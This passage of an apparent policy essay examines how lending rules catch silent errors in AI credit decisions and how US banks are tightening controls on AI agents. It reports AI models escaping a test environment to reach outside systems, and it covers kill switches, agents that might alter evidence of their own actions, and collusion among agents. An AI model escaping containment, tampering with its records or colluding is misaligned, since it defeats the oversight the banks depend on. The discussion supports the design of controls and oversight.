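US law gives the applicant in the example a chance to find the error herself. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell her its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and it can't simply say that her score was too low. These duties apply whatever technology the lender used.

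The letter could give the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which would accurately describe what the model considered. A woman who earns $4,000 a month might find this odd and phone the lender, or she might assume the lender wanted a higher income. The rule doesn't require the letter to state the income figure the lender used. If the letter said "monthly income: $0", she would see the mistake immediately.

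When a refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau, disclose any score it used and the main factors behind it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. But an applicant refused because of Equifax's fixed date could have checked her report and found every entry correct, because the error was in the calculation.

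Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application and related records for 25 months, but it doesn't require anyone to check the reasons in a letter against the applicant's documents before sending it. Suppose 300 applicants receive the same mistaken reason and 5% complain, the same share of patients Cigna expected to appeal. The lender would hear from 15 people, and would notice the pattern only if someone grouped the complaints by reason.

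### Which rules impose which duty

| Rule | Keep a record | Have someone look | Stop when a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 US model guidance | Recommended | Recommended | No general provision |
| OCC framework for examiners | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested, through circuit breakers and kill switches |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required | Required | Required only when the lender has reason to suspect a serious risk |
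| DORA | Required for incidents | Required, with automatic alerts | Required only as part of containing an incident |
| US notice rules | Required | Not required of the lender | Not required |

Even the strictest duty in the table depends on someone recognizing a problem. None of these rules requires a lender to hold an individual application because its income figure is missing.

Securities rules go further. Rule 15c3-5 requires a control that rejects certain orders, and Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with outside records. DORA also has two provisions that resemble acknowledgment between stages. Firms that report trades on behalf of others must check the reports for completeness, identify omissions and request any missing reports again. A financial firm recovering from an incident must check, including through reconciliations, that its data is intact.

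A similar check would have helped the lender that lost 150 of its 10,000 applications. But DORA's completeness check doesn't apply to loan applications, and reconciliation after an incident comes too late to detect it.

### How US banks are limiting their own agents

Banks have begun adding controls that no rule specifically requires. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks reviewed their internal agents after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and gained access to outside systems, including Hugging Face's. No bank has suffered an incident of this kind.

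Four of Reuters' unnamed sources said banks were limiting what agents can access, partly by separating them from critical systems. Four also described reviews of kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. One source described limits on how long agents can keep working, and records of which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. The report doesn't name the banks or say how many have finished this work.

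Three sources said that banks were also separating passwords and activity records from agents more strictly, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. This makes the records more useful for detecting silent failures because they no longer depend on the agent's own account, but someone still has to compare the two.

Most of the other controls address agents that exceed their authority. A time limit can stop an endless loop but not an agent that quickly returns a wrong figure. A kill switch works only after staff know they need it, and using it can cause another silent failure. If staff disconnect an agent with 400 loan applications in progress and the backup process receives only 380, 20 applicants could wait for a decision that nobody is preparing. One source said banks were testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Such tests should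 include a count of the cases handed over.

Regulators have been asking about the same controls. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC want to know how banks limit agents, approve and audit their actions, and shut them down. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, suggested that firms consider tracking agents' actions, monitoring their access to systems and deciding where a person should be involved. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would also cover agents and would have financial firms list their uses of AI, assess how much each one matters and apply controls throughout its life.

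### The dispute over new rules

Supporters of the current approach argue that existing rules already make banks responsible for the results of their systems. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for retail banks, opposed a comprehensive overhaul of existing policy and asked for targeted improvements, including clarification of how regulators' guidance on models and suppliers applies to AI. Six months later, the agencies instead left generative AI and agents out of the new model guidance.

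Britain's FCA similarly said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, which focus on outcomes for customers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

Another argument against detailed rules is that they would soon be out of date. Chris Stanley makes this point in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, though he also argues that banks must govern generative AI without waiting for regulators. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, is more critical and faults the April guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of AI agents themselves.

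In *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* (2025), Damle, a financial risk specialist, argues for specific, enforceable practices: policies for testing, monitoring and retiring agents, caps on the computing resources they can use, and barriers that keep them from colluding. He also wants recurring oversight because agents change over time. In a related argument for monitoring after launch, Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official, told Reuters that agents can behave in ways that earlier testing did not reveal.

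Critics of detailed rules also worry about box-ticking, in which a firm satisfies the wording of a rule without reducing the risk. A bank can do this with Swift's 80% target for confirming payments. But broad rules don't prevent it either, as Knight's assessment of its own controls showed.

Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three US bank regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks formally, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but the policies could also make it harder for examiners to formally criticize a bank that never tests its lending pipeline for missing data. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examinations can tell unsafe uses of technology from well-controlled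 experiments.

The case for a specific rule is strongest where a check takes little work and doesn't depend on the technology. A regulator could require lenders to hold any application whose income figure is missing or doesn't match the applicant's form, and to prove with regular seeded tests that the block works. Like the market access rule, such a rule would require a block but leave its design to the firm. If 300 of 10,000 applications were held and each took ten minutes to resolve, resolving them all would take 50 hours of staff time.
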